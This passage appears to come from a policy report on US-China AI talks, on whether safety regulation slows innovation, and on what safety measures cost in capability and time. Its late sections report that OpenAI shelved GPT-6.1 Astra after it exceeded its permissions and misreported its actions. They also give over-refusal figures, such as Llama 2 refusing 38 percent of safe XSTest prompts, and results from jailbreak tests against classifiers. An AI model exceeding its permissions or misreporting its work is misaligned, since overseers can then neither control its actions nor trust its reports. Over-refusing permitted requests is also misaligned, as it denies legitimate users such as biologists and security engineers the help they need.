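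BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This may be a loose paraphrase of the understanding Bessent described. Nothing in Xinhua's account supports BigGo's claim.

The two leaders most likely discussed human control, agreed on it in general terms and signed nothing. Bessent, who was in the American delegation, gave a specific account, and nothing in the Chinese version contradicts it. But his account calls for some caution, because American officials may have treated Chinese politeness as agreement once already. After the September summit, the White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Two months later, Xinhua was still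 quoting Xi on "artificial intelligence". More than a week after Shenzhen, neither side had explained how the military pledge would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Trump was clearer about what he rejected. He told the wider meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he added that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. That left room for arrangements with China alone. In September, he had also been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A limit on training would threaten that lead, whereas an alert channel and a pledge about human involvement that nobody can check do not.

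Competition went on throughout. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the détente. Bessent denied any contradiction, saying that the pledge on military AI had nothing to do with competition. The Cold War record mostly supports him, since the Soviet Union and the United States signed the naval agreement while each was building warships to use against the other.

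### Amodei's essay and Beijing's reply

On 12 September 2026, two weeks before the agreement on the incident channel, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that the AI industry must slow itself down. He also wanted Washington to block the sale to China of powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and he called for action against chip smugglers and against Chinese use of data centres in other countries.

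China's commerce ministry responded that the essay showed America "pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Researchers interviewed by the *Global Times* accused Amodei of wanting to contain China. One of them, Xiang Ligang, said Amodei accepted that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet proposed to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

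Amodei's two requests are consistent if a secure lead gives the leader time to be cautious, since denying chips to the runner-up protects that lead. But the same chip ban would suit the United States whether it wanted time for safety or permanent dominance. As in Jervis's second condition, Beijing can't tell from the ban itself whether it is defensive or offensive, and it has little reason to assume the more benign motive.

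Actions that would set back anyone seeking dominance are more convincing. An offer to relax the controls in return for inspections would be one example. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model was another, though a small one. Even then, Beijing might reasonably answer that Anthropic can't bind OpenAI, let alone the White House. The commerce ministry had responded to one executive's essay as if it were American policy.

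### Does talk of a race create the race?

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. They cite as precedent past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. In one such case, the missile gap, American fears led the United States to build missiles, which gave Soviet leaders a real reason for alarm.

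The claim that race talk causes racing assumes that American talk leads to American action, and that Chinese leaders respond to the talk or the action by racing. Good evidence supports the first assumption, since officials justified the chip controls partly by the need to stay ahead. The evidence for the second is mixed. China is working much harder to make its own chips than it did before the controls, apparently in response to them. It is less clear that talk alone has changed Chinese spending. China also announced its goal of leading the world in AI in July 2017, before most of the American race talk began.

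The exchange over Amodei's essay shows that Beijing pays attention to such talk and assumes the worst. Friendly gestures can also arouse suspicion. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. In May, Bessent had similarly treated China's interest in guardrails as a sign of weakness.

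Yet despite the harsh words, the two governments agreed on an incident channel only 12 days after the commerce ministry's reply. If race talk alone could lock two countries into a race, this agreement should have been much harder to reach. The evidence therefore does not support the strongest version of the claim, that American talk of a race is enough to create one. A weaker version is plausible, in which race talk makes hostile measures easier to pass in the US and those measures push China towards racing.

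Silence or restraint would not necessarily prevent a race. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, said of the Soviets in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Chinese companies have commercial reasons to pursue AGI whatever Americans say, and China's leaders could decide to race if they came to believe that superintelligence was near. But a government loses little by avoiding needless provocation, and it can still watch for signs of a Chinese crash programme.

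### Which safety knowledge can rivals share?

Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if treaties fail, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. Sharing safety research would also signal that a country did not want a race. They suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as an early step. Even a country working alone could publish what it learned, and others would probably adopt whatever helped them keep control.

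Some safety knowledge also helps a rival compete. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues examined whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). They found that shared protocols and research on ways to verify agreements were suitable areas for cooperation.

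The same three risks can be applied to other kinds of knowledge.

| What a country might share | How it could make a rival safer | How it could help a rival compete |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify an agreement | Both sides can make deals they would otherwise refuse | Very little, if the checks don't reveal models or data |
| Procedures for reporting incidents | Fewer accidents look like attacks | Very little |
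| Tests for dangerous abilities | Developers find dangers before release | Test questions may contain dangerous knowledge, and results reveal what a model can do |
| Methods for controlling a model | Loss of control becomes less likely | A model that obeys is a better product and a better weapon |
| Ways around a model's safeguards | Developers can fix the weakness | An attacker can use it first |

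The hardest decision is whether to share methods for controlling a model. Someone who thinks that losing control is the main danger will want every developer in the world to have the best methods, while someone who mainly fears a Chinese superintelligence under firm Chinese control will oppose sharing them abroad. Rendall and colleagues' argument is strongest for methods that prevent a disaster without making a model much more capable, but researchers can't always tell in advance which methods those will be.

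The testing practices that Bessent hoped to exchange are easier to divide into what can be shared and what can stay secret. American and Chinese laboratories could agree on when to test a model's ability to help with biological weapons, how many experts should try to get dangerous answers out of it and what result should delay its release. They would not have to show each other the questions. McNaughton made a similar division in 1962, when he told the Soviets that a weapon could have a lock but kept its design secret.

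## Does safety regulation slow innovation?

Some regulation does slow innovation. Good studies have found that French labour law and European data protection law each held back some innovation. But much of the harm fell on small firms, whereas the newest American AI laws apply mainly to a few very large developers, which can handle the paperwork far more easily.

### Where the framing came from

The choice between safety and innovation is older than the debate about AI. In the 1990s the Clinton administration let internet companies launch services without asking permission and left most harms to be dealt with as they appeared. Supporters later called this approach permissionless innovation. The rival approach, the precautionary principle, entered the European Union's treaties in the same decade. Under this principle, regulators may restrict something before the evidence is conclusive if it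 might cause serious harm.

Vice President JD Vance brought this dispute to AI diplomacy at a summit in Paris in February 2025. The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had been about AI safety. Nover (2025) reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* that Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead. He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that the new industrial revolution would never happen "if overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks necessary", according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a defence of permissionless innovation against European precaution.

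European leaders argued for safety but also wanted to protect innovation. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that AI "needs the confidence of the people", but promised to cut red tape. President Emmanuel Macron of France offered Europe as a "third way" that would regulate AI without stifling it. The EU's AI Act lists support for innovation among its aims. The two sides disagree more about how much regulation reduces innovation than about whether innovation matters.

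### Why early rules might cost more than they save

The libertarian Cato Institute argues that every promising technology raises fears and that the benefits have always far outweighed the harms. Asbestos is a counterexample, but the institute's other arguments don't depend on this claim. It argues that delay also harms people, such as those whom a self-driving car or a medical tool would have saved. It adds that laws against fraud and discrimination already apply to AI, and that large companies may welcome new rules because they can afford to comply and their smaller competitors can't.

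Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) make a more careful case in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, based on how little regulators can know about a young technology. Their main example is nuclear power. In the 1950s engineers were studying dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules increasingly suited those designs. Light-water reactors came to dominate worldwide, although even at the time experts did not consider them the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. The safety policy may therefore have excluded safer designs.

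Something similar could happen with AI. The first draft of the AI Act, published in 2021, was more than 100 pages long and did not mention large language models. Bryan and Teodoridis also point to growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to understand and control. If so, a limit on model size could block the technology that would make models safer.

They would mostly let companies experiment and make them pay for any harm they cause, with advance restrictions only for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. An advantage is that this leaves most decisions to companies, which usually know more about their products than regulators do. But a company can't pay out more than it owns. If an accident causes $500 billion of damage and the company responsible is worth $50 billion, it faces only a tenth of the cost. Liability is therefore weakest against the disasters that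 worry safety advocates most.

### Why the choice might be false

The legal scholar Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (2026), distinguishes substantive duties from procedural ones. Substantive duties set requirements for the system itself, such as accuracy, explainability or human supervision. They can rule out a whole technique. For example, requiring explainable decisions can exclude the most accurate models. Procedural duties require developers to keep records, document their tests and inform the authorities. They leave developers free to build what they like, and they help victims and regulators find out what went wrong. Herbosch concludes that a few cheap procedural duties could provide much of the benefit of regulation.

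Herbosch also argues that having no AI rules would not give companies certainty. If the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws had passed, people harmed by AI could still have sued under ordinary law. Courts in different states might have ruled differently, so companies would still have faced inconsistent rules, with less guidance on how to avoid liability.

Abiri draws on *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. Bradford accepts that digital rules can impose real costs, especially on small firms. But she attributes Europe's lag in technology mostly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. This is a good reason not to blame the lag on data protection law alone. It doesn't rule out other regulation as a cause, since labour law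 is one of the things that make a labour market inflexible.

Herbosch grants that compliance takes money from research and that even procedural duties are a burden. So the argument shows only that some rules add a lot of safety for a small loss of innovation, not that safety and innovation never conflict.

### French firms that stop at 49 employees

To measure how much safety regulation slows innovation, researchers have to decide what counts as innovation. They might count new firms or products, time how quickly products reach the market, look at what kinds of things people invent, or count how many people use them. A rule can reduce innovation by one measure and increase it by another. For example, a safety test could delay every medical AI tool by three months but persuade twice as many hospitals to buy one.

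In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used patent counts to study how regulation affects innovation in French companies. A company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and meet other obligations. Many firms stay just below 50 employees, and fewer of those firms innovate. This is only weak evidence that the rules reduce innovation, because firms that stay small may be less inventive anyway.

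The economists therefore looked at how firms responded when demand grew in foreign markets they already exported to. A firm doesn't control such growth, but it has more reason to innovate when its market expands. Firms generally responded by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. The data covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to the American think tank ITIF (2021), which summarized an earlier version of the paper.

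Aghion and colleagues used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules reduced innovation by 5.7 percent, about as much as a 2.6 percent tax on profits would. Annual economic growth would fall from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so they are less certain than the finding about firms near the threshold. They also leave out any benefits of the rules, such as those to employees.

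The loss was confined to patents for small improvements, because the threshold has little effect on the incentive to pursue breakthroughs. If crossing it costs a firm €100,000 a year, an improvement that would bring in €60,000 a year isn't worth the growth it requires, but a breakthrough worth €2 million is.

Other labour laws seem to have had different effects. Aghion and colleagues cite research in which innovation rose after American states made it harder to fire people, perhaps because employers could no longer use the threat of dismissal to take advantage of inventive staff. They also cite a study of multinational companies in which strict job protection reduced radical innovation but not small improvements, the opposite of the French result.

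### What data protection law did to apps and start-ups

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, and companies that break it can face fines of up to 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2 percent. The number of successful new apps also fell by more than 40 percent, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed, so a law that nearly halves the number of new apps also prevents many successful ones.

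In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law would reduce the value consumers get from apps by 32 percent, not counting the value of better privacy. Apps became less intrusive, but this trend had begun before the law.

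The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. GDPR applies to any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is based, so there were few unaffected apps to compare with. Anything else that changed in the Play Store in 2018 could explain part of the fall. The developers' answers suggest that GDPR was at least one of the causes.

A study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital investment in European and American start-ups from January 2014 to April 2019. After GDPR, European start-ups made 26.1 percent fewer deals a month than expected from the American trend, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was larger for companies up to three years old (30.3 percent) and for those that relied heavily on data (about 31 percent). It was also larger in the first six months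 than in the next six, so some of it may have been a temporary reaction to uncertainty.

Some of this investment may have moved rather than vanished. If Europe and America each had 100 deals a month and 10 moved from Europe to America, Europe would have 90 and America 110. Europe would then be 18 percent behind America, although the total would still be 200. The loss would be real for a European government either way, but if the deals had only moved, it would be weaker evidence of what happens when every major country adopts similar rules.

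GDPR looks better in studies of established firms. ZEW's *How Stricter Data Protection Regulations Impact Innovation in Firms* reports that 40 percent of firms in Germany said the law had affected their innovation. *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Product Innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) found that it shifted firms from radical innovation towards improving existing products. Blind, Niebel and Rammer think it forced firms to reorganise their data, which revealed ways to improve what they already sold, while complying left less time for anything entirely new. An earlier version, *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation* (Rammer, Blind and Niebel, 2022), found that total innovation activity rose, and that larger and older firms earned more from the improvements than smaller and younger ones did.

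GDPR therefore looks disastrous judged by the number of new apps, though mildly helpful if we count German firms that improved a product. It also favoured small improvements over breakthroughs, the opposite of the French threshold's effect. These differences make it risky to predict an AI law's effects from a general belief that regulation helps or hurts innovation.

### Can rules make companies more inventive?

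In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovate enough to offset some or all of the cost of complying. This idea is known as the Porter hypothesis. Establishing that the innovation covers the cost of complying is much harder than establishing that rules prompt innovation.

Abiri cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies as confirming that environmental regulation consistently drives innovation. Another of Abiri's sources, a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, concludes more modestly that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage the invention of cleaner technology. Together, these sources support the claim that regulation redirects innovation better than the claim that it increases innovation overall. A carmaker that must cut emissions will put more engineers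 to work on batteries, but some of those engineers would otherwise have been inventing something else.

Abiri's best-known example is California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles, which Abiri credits with giving rise to Tesla. The rule did help, since Tesla earned money by selling credits to carmakers that didn't meet the requirement. But one success doesn't show how often such rules work.

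A rule can be worthwhile even if it changes only the direction of research and not the total amount. If AI developers had to show that their models were hard to misuse, more researchers would work on that problem. Society could gain from this shift because companies have too little reason to fund such work when other people bear most of the harm from misuse.

Regulators can also help companies try things out. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs a "sandbox" in which firms test new financial products under supervision. According to figures Abiri reports, the sandbox cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent, and firms that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The second figure surely exaggerates the benefit, because the regulator chose which firms to admit and may well have chosen the promising ones. Abiri also cites a 2024 study by Giulio Cornelli and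 colleagues that found a much smaller funding increase of 15 percent. The AI Act provides for sandboxes too, although Herbosch doubts they will help much if companies must follow all the rules as soon as they launch.

Abiri offers less evidence about AI itself. He cites IBM's own report that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time needed to clear outside data by 58 percent. He also cites a survey as specific to AI, but it was about what would help the market for digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. Abiri acknowledges that badly designed rules do damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

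### Drug approval, where delay and haste can both kill

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without more evidence that it was safe. The drug, already on sale in Europe, caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American. The victims of slow approval are harder to identify, because nobody can be sure which patients a drug would have saved. During the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, patients protested outside the FDA because they feared dying before it approved new drugs.

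Suppose a new drug would save 500 lives a month if it works, but if it has a hidden defect, it would kill 10,000 people before anyone noticed. A six-month trial would reliably reveal the defect.

| Chance of a hidden defect | Expected deaths from waiting six months | Expected deaths from releasing it now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,700 | 1,000 | Release |
| 30% | 2,100 | 3,000 | Test first |

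The two choices are equally good when the chance of a defect is about 23 percent. If researchers could complete the trial in three months, that figure would fall to about 13 percent, so caution would be worthwhile in more cases.

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency has worked to deadlines. Abiri reports that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the fees to about 9.9 months in recent years, even as the number of approvals rose. Much of the earlier delay evidently came from a staff shortage rather than the safety standards themselves. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

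The same arithmetic applies to an AI model that could speed up medical research but might also help someone make a biological weapon. However, the risks of an AI model are harder to estimate than those of a drug, which regulators can assess through trials on a limited number of patients. Experts disagree widely about how likely a frontier model is to contribute to a disaster. A developer also can't recall a model's weights after releasing them.

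### What the new AI laws require and cost

| Law | Who has to comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that make or use AI in sensitive areas, such as education and law enforcement | Manage risks, document the system, ensure accuracy and human oversight |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with many uses | Document the model; manage serious risks if it is among the most powerful |
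| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Keep records of tests, guard against severe harm, report incidents |

The Act's rules for high-risk systems are its most demanding and contain most of the substantive duties that worry Herbosch. Herbosch also criticises the Act for defining AI so broadly that it covers some fairly harmless software, and for not fitting with existing law. For example, a company can comply with the Act and still lose a discrimination lawsuit.

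A 2021 study for the European Commission, one of Herbosch's sources on costs, estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The initial cost would be 19 to 33 percent of annual revenue for a start-up with revenue of €1 million, but less than 0.004 percent for a company with revenue of €10 billion. The study predates the final version of the Act, so actual costs could be quite different.

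Companies that follow official technical standards are presumed to comply with the Act, which should make compliance simpler and more certain. But the standards were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It also proposed giving mid-sized companies some of the relief that small ones already get. A postponement spares companies from guessing what the standards will require, but it also penalises those that prepared early.

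California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is closer to what Herbosch recommends. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all covered developers normally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state. Developers don't need the state's permission to release a model. Companies that sell in Europe already have to document their models there, so SB 53 should add less work for them.

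New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. That version defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and it required developers to have safeguards against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027, so its results can't be measured yet.

There is also probably no convincing estimate yet of how SB 53 has affected innovation. The law is less than a year old, and it covers so few companies that researchers would struggle to separate its effects from other influences on those companies. Herbosch's view that such duties cost little is plausible, but it is based on what the duties require and on advance estimates, not on measured results.

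China offers some early evidence on how much safety rules delay AI products. Since 2023 it has required developers to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. Abiri reports that this held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. But most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardised, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. A new rule may therefore delay the first companies to face it much longer than those that come later.

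### Do the older findings apply to the largest AI developers?

The French study is a poor guide to SB 53. A firm with 49 employees may well decide that a modest expansion isn't worth the cost of a works council, but a developer earning $490 million a year is very unlikely to turn down business to avoid publishing a safety framework. Even if complying cost it $5 million a year, that would be about 1 percent of its revenue.

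Thresholds based on computing power are easier to avoid, since a developer can train a model just below the limit. The Cato Institute says such thresholds favour large companies over newcomers with more efficient methods. That seems inconsistent with a law that exempts smaller models, because a newcomer that achieves the same results with less computing power would be exempt. The more likely problem is that dangerous models will fall below the threshold as methods improve.

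GDPR is more relevant to the AI Act's high-risk rules. These rules reach many small firms that use other companies' models to build products such as software for sorting job applications. Like app developers, these firms can't be sure which products will succeed, and a fixed cost could stop many of them from trying. If so, the Act would reduce the number of products and perhaps adoption, even if it had no effect on the frontier. Regulation could also increase adoption by building trust, as von der Leyen hopes, but neither Herbosch nor Abiri measures this for AI.

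For the largest developers, time probably matters more than money. If a new model stays ahead of its rivals for four months, a compulsory one-month review uses up a quarter of that lead. A review that applied to every developer would leave their ranking about the same, but users would still wait a month longer for each advance. A law that required approval before release would therefore be much more likely than SB 53 to slow frontier development. The FDA's experience suggests that the delay would depend heavily on how many qualified reviewers the regulator had.

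Better evidence will partly depend on rules that require companies to provide it. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that AI policy had to be based on empirical evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that demanding strong evidence before passing any rule can prevent people from gathering that evidence. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company never published a report on the technical and organisational choices that led to this.

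Bryan and Teodoridis want regulators to learn more before they restrict a technology, and Casper and colleagues want rules that make learning possible. A law that starts by requiring records and incident reports could satisfy both. But it would reveal harms more readily than lost opportunities, because incident reports don't cover products that were never released. Regulators could partly correct this by also recording how long each requirement delays a release and how much it costs.

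## Does making a model safer cost capability, time or money?

Making a model safer usually reduces its capability, takes time and costs money, though how much depends on the safety measure. Training models to follow instructions has reduced their capability only a little and made them far more useful. Removing a dangerous skill reduces capability more, but losing that skill is the purpose. A delay of a few weeks can use up much of a company's lead while barely postponing dangerous AI. The trade-off over money is the hardest to avoid, because a chip or a researcher can work on only one thing at a time.

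Together, these losses are called the safety cost. Companies bear it even without any legal requirements, so it is separate from the cost of complying with regulation.

### How OpenAI made a model more useful and slightly worse

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. A model with only this training can be capable but unhelpful. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3 in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more requests for stories.

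Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI dealt with this in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings.
3. GPT-3 wrote new answers, the second model scored them, and further training made high-scoring answers more likely.

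In 85 percent of comparisons, contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to answers from GPT-3. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

But the training made the model worse at reading comprehension, at predicting how everyday scenes continue and at translating French into English. The researchers called this an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would not adopt safety methods with a high tax. They removed most of it by mixing some of the original pretraining into the third step. The model then predicted everyday scenes better than GPT-3 did, but was still worse at reading comprehension and translation.

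InstructGPT also hedged too much. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it listed the many factors involved instead of predicting the outcome. The researchers suspected that this was because they had told contractors to reward humility.

GPT-3 was a weak model by today's standards, so the size of its losses is weak evidence about current models. The more lasting lesson is that the losses depended partly on the training method. A better method restored most of the lost skills without making the model less helpful.

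### Do safety tests measure safety?

People like clever answers, so a test of how well a model satisfies people is partly a test of how clever it is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured the size of this overlap. It combined the results of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, then checked whether tests that researchers use to measure safety ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100 percent would mean exactly the same order.

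MT-Bench, in which an AI model grades conversations, had a 78.7 percent correlation with capability. The correlation was 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Capability tests have an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so these two tests of alignment with human preferences correlated with capability about as closely as another capability test would.

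A company could therefore train a bigger model, see its safety score rise and announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The finding also weakens one argument that making a model safer doesn't reduce its capability. When safety and capability scores rise together, it may be because both measure capability.

However, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena mostly reward helpfulness, and other kinds of safety don't follow the same pattern. In 2025 Ren and other colleagues published MASK, a test of honesty. It compares a model's answer to a neutral question with what the model says under pressure to answer differently. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were no more honest, so a developer that wants this kind of honesty has to work on it separately.

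### Is losing a dangerous skill a cost?

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot quantified how much capability its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had lost because of one safety measure. During training, Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the exercises in which the model learns by trial and error. It hoped to weaken the model's hacking ability while keeping its general programming skill, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Reuters report.

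Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The 9.5-point drop is what people worried about criminals want, but it is a real loss to a hospital engineer trying to find holes in the hospital's software before an attacker does. Moonshot argues that open-weight models can improve security by letting more organisations check their own systems. A company that runs its model on its own servers can limit hacking capabilities to customers it has vetted. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi, so it had to choose one version for both attackers and defenders.

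The safety gain was modest too. Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57 points higher than K3, and the cuts removed only a sixth of that increase. NIST, the American standards agency, found that even K3 was better at hacking than the strongest open-weight model of June 2026. Most of K3.1 Pro's improvement probably came from better programming in general, since exploiting a flaw and repairing it require much of the same knowledge. If so, Moonshot could not have reduced the model's hacking ability to K3's level without making it worse at programming.

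The cuts made K3.1 Pro less dangerous than it would otherwise have been, though it is still much more dangerous than K3. Attackers who want an open-weight model can already get a slightly better one from DeepSeek, so the release fits Moonshot's stated aim of not publishing weights that would extend the limit of what such models can do in cyberattacks.

The cuts do not seem to have made K3.1 Pro much worse at ordinary work. Moonshot reports that it scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI programming agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2 percent. On another of Moonshot's tests, the share of false claims fell from 23.4 percent for K3 to 8.3 percent for K3.1 Pro. But the version without the cuts might have done better. Measuring any loss exactly would require running both versions of K3.1 Pro on the same ordinary tasks, as Moonshot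 did with hacking tasks.

### When safeguards refuse the wrong people

Developers can also leave a skill in the model and train it to refuse dangerous requests, or add filters that block them. This makes the model less useful to people whose harmless requests look dangerous. In *XSTest*, Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions of this kind, such as how to "kill" a computer process. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 with its default instructions fully refused 38 percent of them.

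Later safeguards have been much more precise. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes filters that check both the user's request and the model's answer. In a test with thousands of attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous answers, the filters cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. They also refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and made the model almost 24 percent more expensive to run. About a year later, Anthropic reported that a redesigned version wrongly refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests and added about 1 percent to the computing needed.

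Even a refusal rate of 0.05 percent means 50,000 refusals in 100 million harmless requests. These refusals also affect some users more than others. Someone planning a holiday will probably never get one, while a biologist who studies viruses or an engineer who tests networks may get them every week.

### The release that OpenAI gave up

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But OpenAI shelved it in late September, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

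Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and the other of how it reported what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The model was supposed to be more capable but was less safe by these measures, which suggests that OpenAI's tests measured something other than capability.

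The delay did OpenAI less harm than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a new model. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, "AI #195", November 2026), so customers waited less than two months longer for an improvement. They might not have wanted GPT-6.1 Astra anyway. An assistant that can work alone for hours is much less useful if it exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so part of the apparent sacrifice for safety was ordinary quality control.

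In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit but objects to leaving such decisions to a private company. The cost is one reason to share that concern. OpenAI was able to skip a release a few weeks after its last one, but a company that was short of money or falling behind would find that much harder.

### How six weeks can equal three days

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Dario Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

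The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, modelled the effect and estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this is probably a slight underestimate.

Both figures can be right. Six weeks is the delay in starting one training run, and two to three days is the delay in AI becoming dangerous. Only pretraining stops, so Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments and improving their methods. The run that starts in January will use better methods than one that started in November. By the time AI becomes dangerous, the company will have made up almost all the lost time.

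Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, which the same forecasters expect to matter more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI).

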